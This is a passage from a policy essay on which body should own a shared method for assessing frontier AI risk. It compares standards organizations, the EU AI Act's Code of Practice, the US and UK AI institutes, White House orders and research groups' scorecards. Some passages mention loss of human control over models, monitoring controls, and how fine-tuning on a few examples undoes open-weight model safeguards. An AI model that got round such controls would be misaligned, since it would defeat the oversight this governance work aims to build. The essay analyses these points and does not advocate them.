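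The frameworks also contained little about the limits of their authors' knowledge. Some developers use results from similar earlier models to decide how much testing a new one needs. The medical-device standard, ISO 14971, lets a manufacturer reuse a similar device's risk analysis only after systematically examining how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. The frameworks did not make clear whether AI developers examine the differences between models in this way.

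The standards had gaps of their own. They rarely called for outside testing, which the memo describes as crucial for frontier AI. The general standards had no equivalent of the early-warning tests some developers use to decide when a model needs deeper study, and no explicit procedure for reporting serious incidents. They also start from a product's intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Anyone applying them to such a model would have to work out its possible misuses, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider existing methods for anticipating misuse immature.

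Even the standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes. ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A committee that started from ISO 31000 might let a model's benefits offset its dangers in the risk estimate, while one that started from ISO 14971 would leave the benefits to whoever decides what risk is acceptable. The second approach suits a shared method better because it keeps the estimate separate from that decision.

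The memo recommends that future standards combine the discipline of older standards with the frontier-specific practices of the frameworks. For example, a developer would have to define risk and, if it counted only added risk, name the baseline. This would be an improvement because readers could see when two companies used different baselines, but it would not make the companies use the same one.

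Countries might well agree to require disclosure long before they agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and a committee cannot create one by voting. If the committee insisted on agreement, the result would probably be a long delay or a text vague enough for everyone to accept.

### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The European Union has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for its AI Act on a demanding schedule. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume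 it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, more than a year before the requirements would apply. By that spring the two organizations expected much of the work to run into 2026.

In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures that allowed a draft to be published without a final vote if it won its enquiry vote, and assigned a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. These shortcuts weakened the consensus that gives a formal standard its authority, because fewer people wrote the text and national members lost a chance to reject it.

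The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, then moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. AI inside products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment's recitals attribute the change to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

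The Commission announced the citation of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard came almost three and a half years after the request and was nearly 18 months late. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is about how a company organizes its work.

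I would not count on a frontier committee being much faster than the European one. It might avoid some of the delay, because it would write one method for a few developers, whereas the Commission requested a whole set of standards for many industries while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. But the European committee had a legal deadline and strong political pressure, and its subjects were better understood than the risk from a model that can attack computer networks on its own.

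None of this delayed the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the AI Act that covers frontier AI. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. For these models the EU used a code of practice, which it could finish without waiting for a harmonised standard.

### Faster documents

Standards organizations also publish documents that need less agreement.

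| Document | Who must agree | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | Two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote | The wider enquiry; a competing specification may exist beside it |
| Publicly available specification | A simple majority of those members | More of the consensus, and permanence, since it normally lasts six years at most |
| Workshop agreement | The people who take part in the workshop | Any vote by countries, and permanence, since it also lasts six years at most |

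A workshop can finish in about a year, but if it were full of developers' staff, they would come close to owning the frontier method under a standards organization's name. Technical specifications keep a vote of countries and suit subjects that are still developing. Competing specifications can coexist, so ISO and IEC could publish one that counts added risk and another that counts all AI-assisted successes. That might be a good way to try out both rules, but developers could pick the more convenient one.

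These documents also lack legal force in Europe. Only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a developer that followed a technical specification or workshop agreement would get no presumption of conformity.

Another fast route is also abbreviated PAS. ISO and IEC let certain outside organizations submit a specification they have already written, which goes directly to a vote of countries as a draft international standard. W3C, the consortium that writes the technical standards for the web, can do this, but it submits only specifications that have completed its own full approval process. The experts can therefore work at their own pace before the countries vote.

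### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, a new body with access to this route, is already working on AI. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard, the testing company Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI, but not Anthropic or Meta.

Appia aims to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. One layer of its specifications will cover what the standards and laws require, and another will cover how to evaluate whether a system meets those requirements. The documents will be free to read. According to the Appia Foundation, members write them in working groups open to every member, and an advisory board will bring in academics, governments and civil society. Under the host organization's usual procedure, described in the Joint Development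 Foundation's *Introduction to Standards for OSS Projects*, a steering committee gives final approval. The host can also submit specifications to ISO and IEC for a vote, and Appia expects that some of its work may eventually become formal standards.

Meeting the specifications will not prove that a company has obeyed the law. Appia calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status" and leaves the legal question to each jurisdiction.

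The design also lets companies in a supply chain use each other's evidence. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, another adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel system, and the employer configures it. Each would show that it had met the criteria for its own part, and the others could rely on that evidence without repeating the tests.

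This works less well for catastrophic risk, because a model's abilities depend on the tools and resources people give it. If a developer showed that a model could not break into a well-defended network, and a customer then gave it hacking tools and far more computing power, the earlier result would no longer apply. Appia could reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to report the conditions behind every result. OpenAI already recommends that outside evaluators disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A specification based on those disclosures would provide much of the reporting format for a shared method.

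The calculation rule would be harder for Appia, which translates existing standards. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 contains a rule for estimating catastrophic risk, so Appia's members would have to invent one, and they include companies whose models would be assessed with it. Clubic similarly criticizes the whole project because its founders are writing rules they will have to follow.

Appia's members may want different things from it. Its executive director, Craig Shank, introduced it with examples of AI that makes decisions about loans, schools and jobs. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said it could turn emerging frontier practices into specifications and standards. Appia was still drafting in 2026, so it is too early to know how much frontier work it will do.

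### What a formal standard is worth

The best argument for ownership by a formal standards organization is its reach. ISO has members in most countries, including China, whose developers would have little reason to accept a method written by their American competitors. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that regulate products must generally base their rules on any relevant international standards. An ISO method for frontier AI could therefore enter national laws without each government negotiating its own. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), argues that international standards help different countries' rules fit together. The ICC represents businesses, which benefit from having fewer sets of rules to follow, but regulators comparing developers in different countries would benefit too.

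National voting also gives a formal standard more legitimacy than an industry agreement has, although less than the one-country-one-vote rule suggests. Countries vote on texts that experts have spent years shaping, and an organization that cannot pay someone to attend for years will have little say in them. Large companies can afford this much more easily than universities or charities can, so the companies have considerable weight in the European committees. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organizations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

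The finished text usually costs money as well. A single ISO standard can cost well over 100 Swiss francs, and copyright stops a buyer from posting it online. The expense would be trivial for OpenAI, but it might matter to a journalist or student who wanted to check a developer's calculation, particularly if the standard referred to several others. Even Appia's free specifications may refer to standards that readers have to buy. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling does not make ISO's whole catalogue free.

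A formal standards organization would also leave several of the custodian's jobs undone. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies or approve the auditors who do, and it has no way to rule on whether a developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. It is especially unsuited to secret tests, because drafts pass through committees in dozens of countries and the final text is sold, so a set of dangerous biology questions could not be part of the standard. The standard could define what a good test must measure, but another body would have to write the questions, guard them and replace any that leaked.

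## Should government institutes own it?

Unlike ISO, a government institute could keep test questions secret. It could also ask intelligence agencies what real attackers are trying to do. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

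Both institutes test unreleased models from leading developers, so either could plausibly maintain a shared method. However, neither can require a developer to submit a model for testing or act on the results.

### Two institutes compared

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
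| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, including unreleased models |
| Published methods | Draft guidelines, but little detail on its own tests | Free testing software and research papers |
| Record of revision | Two drafts of its misuse guidelines, in 2024 and 2025 | Frequent software updates with a public log |

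The budget figures come from two estimates. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, apparently because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, bringing CAISI's budget for the year to about $15 million.

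Official pages largely confirm press reports about CAISI's access to models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026 by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. It also announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that build on earlier partnerships. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five companies. The evaluation count doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested or whether any result changed a release.

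CAISI has unusually deep access to developers' models. Developers often give it versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But a developer that disliked how a shared method assessed its model could stop cooperating, and CAISI could not compel it to continue.

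The UK institute depends on goodwill too, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The difference could partly reflect what each institute was willing to make public.

The British institute also shares more of its tools. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running model tests. Inspect's changelog is a modest form of change control, because anyone can see what changed and when. Inspect would cover only the testing part of a shared method.

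CAISI's predecessor issued draft guidelines on misuse risk in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, five days before the change of president. CAISI has since publicly assessed several Chinese models but has revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Its parent agency, NIST, has begun grading models in selected areas on its own secret test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

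### What joint testing revealed

Institutes that wanted to share a method would first have to get similar results when they tested the same model. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to see how hard this is.

The first was a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were missing from a supplied text. The second used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages to check whether two models' safeguards worked outside English. In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on hacking.

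The institutes were mainly studying their own testing. They found that scores could depend on settings that readers of the final report might never notice, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts allowed and how random the model's answers were. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. For agents, testers also had to read the record of each attempt, since a broken tool can make an agent fail even when the task isn't too hard for it.

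A shared method would therefore have to fix the important settings or require results across a range of them. The network would be a sensible place to work out those settings, but it cannot bind its members. The joint tests also covered only model behaviour, so the institutes never had to agree on the number of attackers or on a counting rule.

### A mandate that kept changing

A custodian needs to outlast the government that creates it. The US institute has survived a change of president, but with a different purpose.

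In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help the United States dominate international AI standards. Both duties remain in its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They would be awkward for the custodian of a shared method, because a foreign government that proposed a stricter counting rule would be negotiating with a body whose job includes resisting burdensome foreign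 regulation.

The leadership changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. It had realized that he was a former Anthropic researcher, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. Burns's appointment did create a real conflict of interest to manage, but few people learn how to test frontier models without working for a developer. An institute that cannot hire people who have worked for developers will struggle to find a qualified director.

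Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban was either incomplete or came late in the month. According to NIST, the centre has also issued guidance under its newest name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. If the custodian of a shared method could not publish its results, outsiders would be unable to compare developers.

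It has also become less clear whom the centre reports to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which is reasonable because it had little of either. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and his chief of staff and will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* in the Hindustan Times.

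Britain also changed its institute's remit in February 2025, when it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities, so the change would have done much less damage to a shared method for assessing catastrophic risk.

An American statute could offer some protection. A House committee voted unanimously in June to put CAISI into law, with an authorized budget of $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senators introduced their own bill in February, two years after an earlier version cleared a committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators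 Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Either bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still decide how much of the authorized money to provide, and the administration would still choose the director.

### How the executive orders shrank

The US government does have power over developers, but it has used that power without relying much on CAISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for almost three weeks. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and its director received a technical briefing. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. If CAISI had owned a shared method, its estimate might not have influenced the decision any more than its testing did.

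Attempts to create a regular system met similar problems. In May Trump planned to sign an order giving the government up to 90 days' access to the most powerful models before their release, but he withdrew it on 21 May. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to warn that it would slow innovation, according to reports cited in The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. Participation would have been voluntary, but Sacks worried that a later government could make it compulsory. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also credits Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg with stopping the order. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after he withdrew it.

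Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes it as a framework for vetting national security risks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains that the revised version reduced the 90 days to 30 and, like the May draft, ruled out mandatory licensing. Technology companies had asked for 14 days.

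The June order also divided the testing work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that government assessments could build on CAISI's existing work. Rubin, Gass and colleagues write in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary process for working with developers before a release.

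Another draft order would have gone further by calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order's failure led the three companies to plan their own Standards Authority. In *US still pinning down AI approach*, Hess (2026) described a partly public body that would supervise model releases and reported on 28 August that progress had stalled.

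Zuckerberg had discussed the plan with Trump by phone during the week of 17 August. He didn't ask the president to abandon it, but argued that the new body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The News International reports that Trump called Zuckerberg, while Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reports that Zuckerberg called Trump. Constantin's title indicates that industry would have run the new body under either design then being considered.

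It is hard to tell how much any single call mattered. But executives whose companies would be affected by these orders were among those trying to influence them, and could speak to the president privately. If a government owned the method, a developer might be able to weaken it without a seat on the drafting committee.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg proposed it at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

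Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed dates for several of the steps. The table shows the Accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), beside the milestones reported by CNA (2026).

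| Accord, 29 September | Milestone, 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
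| An independent board committee that receives the findings | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Meetings between companies to establish standards and best practices | No date reported |

The dates are an improvement, because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. Less is settled about what the auditor should look for, since each company will write its own minimum standards, due a month after the auditor arrives. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company with weak controls could pass, because the auditor judges only whether the controls operate as intended.

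The joint work on standards is the step closest to a shared method, but it has no reported date and no owner. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to a government-owned method. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms these models could cause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can do this. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The code took about nine months from the start of drafting to publication, while the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took more than four times as long.

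The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to do the drafting, and nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. They included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi, lead author of the Oxford comparison of safety frameworks and standards. Roughly a thousand people and organizations could comment on successive drafts, and developers had separate workshops with the experts.

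The safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over a model.

The assessment begins with information from outside the model, such as incident data, forecasts and expert interviews. The developer then tests the model, maps how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk and adds safeguards if necessary. Independent evaluators must normally take part. The developer must send the AI Office a report on the model, usually before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

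The chapter provides most of a shared method, since it requires developers to estimate risk and report on a common set of topics. But the estimate can be a probability, a score or a qualitative rating, and the chapter sets no single rule for producing it. Developers also define their own tiers of acceptable risk, so the AI Office may still be unable to compare their reports.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the law behind it either way. Those that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must demonstrate it by other means. The Commission and the member states' AI board confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose. The Code doesn't give developers the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and such a standard could later replace it.

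Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the powers that the British and American institutes lack. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

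The AI Office is also responsible for revising the Code. Under the AI Act, it must encourage reviews, particularly as standards emerge, and the Commission has planned for one at least every two years. That is faster than ISO's usual five years but too slow for individual tests. The Code partly avoids this problem because it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations without listing them. Developers can adopt a better test immediately, but they may disagree about which is best, and then the AI Office has to decide.

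European rules are also open to political pressure, as the Digital Omnibus showed when it delayed the high-risk requirements. But the delay required a published proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states, so opponents could see it coming and argue against it. That was much harder with the American orders.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 Australia announced a plan for a new regulator to enforce mandatory rules on frontier AI companies, with significant penalties, and for the Australian AI Safety Institute to supply technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

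The last duty is unusual because it builds revision into the law. If the regulator could update a technical standard under existing legislation, companies would have to respond to the change without a new act of parliament. For instance, the institute could recommend a new cyber scenario, and the regulator could add it to the standard.

Much depends on who writes the updates, which the announcement leaves open. If the standards came from abroad, Australia would have little control over the method it enforced, including the counting rule. If ministers could rewrite the standards freely, a new government could quickly weaken them. It would help to require published evidence and consultation for each change, with a shorter procedure for emergencies.

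The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It also has not said what independent evaluation would involve, how large the penalties would be or when the rules would start. But it has political reasons to continue. It announced the plan on the day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation from a parliamentary committee.

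### Secrets, salaries and borders

Governments know more than developers about who might misuse a model. In the invented example, the result depends on an estimate of 50 attempts a year. An intelligence agency that tracks groups seeking biological weapons might be able to tell a custodian that 50 was far too high, or that the groups had recently become more competent. The UK institute is well placed to get this help. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in 2025, used to work at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

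Developers and the public cannot easily challenge an estimate that rests on secret evidence. If the NSA's classified benchmarks showed that a model was dangerous but CAISI's unclassified tests did not, the developer might not be allowed to learn why the results differed, and a European regulator probably would not be told. A government custodian could publish the counting rule and a range for each secret input, and let reviewers with security clearance check the rest. Outsiders could then at least see how much the estimate depended on the secret inputs.

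Money limits how much of this an institute can do itself. Most US federal pay scales stop just below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. At $200,000 each, CAISI's $10 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. Testing also gets more expensive as models take on longer tasks, since an agent may need to run for hours and repeat each task many times. The House bill would double the centre's budget but keep a cap on how many critical technical experts it can hire. An institute this small could own the text of a method, but to run many of the tests it would have to borrow staff and computers from the companies it assesses or pay outside evaluators.

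A national owner would also have trouble winning acceptance abroad. China is unlikely to adopt a method from an American centre that exists partly to promote American dominance of AI standards, and European governments might hesitate too. Britain's institute has less of this problem, but most of the companies it studies are based in the United States. The EU can regulate any developer that sells in its market, wherever it is based. Its authority is less certain over a model that a developer in California uses only for its own research, although a model that automates AI research could be dangerous before anyone sells it.

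## Should independent researchers own it?

Research groups can work across borders more easily than a government institute can. One panel of experts graded companies from the United States, China and Europe for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, has written risk frameworks with Chinese developers.

Other groups have already supplied pieces of a shared method. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. It became a separate organization in 2023 and that year helped develop the if-then approach that Anthropic used in its first safety framework. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. SaferAI has published criteria for judging developers' risk management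 and worked on quantitative risk models, which split a harmful scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each. Of these pieces, the risk models are closest to the calculation rule that a shared method needs.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The SaferAI team used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

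On each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means that it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A company that said it "may" do something scored lower than one that said it will. One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it would accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

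One researcher scored three of the four subjects and another scored governance. Two others checked every score for consistency between companies. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can see which passage it depends on.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

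| Subject | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but copying would help much less with risk analysis, which is the main purpose of a shared method. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closer than most by naming a level of harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks), but it didn't say what probability of such an event it would accept.

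None of the companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score for measures against loss of human control was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They read only the frameworks, so a company could lose marks for good practices it hadn't documented and keep marks for promises it had broken. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. The criteria also reward a company for having a process even if the process is bad, so a capability threshold could score well despite being too high to catch a dangerous model. Reasonable assessors might also disagree over whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%.

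Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is for a version of the framework that the company replaced in February 2026. More importantly for a shared method, none of the scores measures the risk from a model. Anthropic could have the best framework of the twelve and still train a more dangerous model than Cohere, because Anthropic's models are more capable.

SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection in two footnotes, but they describe no recusal or separate review for G42 in their account of the scoring process. Readers can check the published reasoning, and 24% is a low score. Still, Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, also led the work that the criteria come from. If SaferAI owned the shared method, it would have written the rules, advised a developer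 on meeting them and then judged the result. It would need to keep its advisers away from the scoring, and a small organization might have to bring in outsiders to do that.

### Grades from a panel

The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more than frameworks. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for controlling far more capable AI. Seven outside experts assigned letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic did best, with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

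For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. The panel put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI's overall scores had put Meta one percentage point ahead. The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, which may explain some of the difference. The panel also had no fixed weights, so each expert could decide which indicators mattered most. That freedom is useful when experts are giving an opinion, but a shared method has to specify how assessors should weigh the same evidence.

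Even converting a score into a letter grade needs a rule. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the accompanying text, for the same score of 2.28.

The index also mixes measurement with the institute's policy views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Whether to ban a technology is a question of risk tolerance, and a company's signature doesn't make its current model any safer, though supporters of the ban might see it as a sign of responsibility. An advocacy group that owned the method could bias it towards caution, as developers could towards leniency.

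### A framework written with a developer

Concordia AI's main framework, written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reached version 2.0 in July 2026. In November, Concordia and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. AI45Lab publishes a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework online and offers a technical report that applies it.

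*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the six stages of the main framework, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the result, reduces the risk and puts people in charge of the whole process. Much of the usual advice for these stages relies on controls that a developer loses when it publishes the weights, including the power to withdraw the model.

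The companion therefore changes the test, requiring developers to find the worst version of the model that somebody else could make from it. Testers retrain the model on harmful material and edit its weights to see which dangerous abilities emerge. Safeguards often fail under this treatment. By retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, attackers have undone leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge, according to Tse and colleagues. Only one skilled team needs to succeed, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else.

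For the same reason, an open model should cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, then compares the resulting danger with society's capacity to withstand harm. The decision falls into one of three zones:

- green, in which the developer releases the weights in full
- yellow, in which it releases the model in stages or limits access, for instance to vetted researchers
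- red, in which it suspends the release.

If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting platforms and other companies can only try to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues therefore favour early precautions by developers, especially filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, although they can still supply it in a prompt.

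The companion has no numerical thresholds or formula for combining its considerations. Developers choose a zone by "holistic judgment", so two developers with identical test results could choose different zones.

Five of the named contributors came from Concordia and three from Z.AI. Z.AI had experience releasing open models, and working on the text may have encouraged it to manage risk more formally. Earlier that year, it had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no published safety framework and had commissioned no independent testing before releasing its model.

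Z.AI's involvement also gave it influence over rules that affect its business. Tse and colleagues cite the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, based on its own announcement. They recommend lighter checks for open models well behind the closed frontier, and treat a model as adding little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. They acknowledge that this moving baseline can lead to risk creep. They also leave out loss of control, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

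Each choice has a reasonable argument for it, but Z.AI could benefit from all of them. Outside researchers gave feedback on the text, but a custodian would do better to let some of them vote on it.

### Who pays the evaluators?

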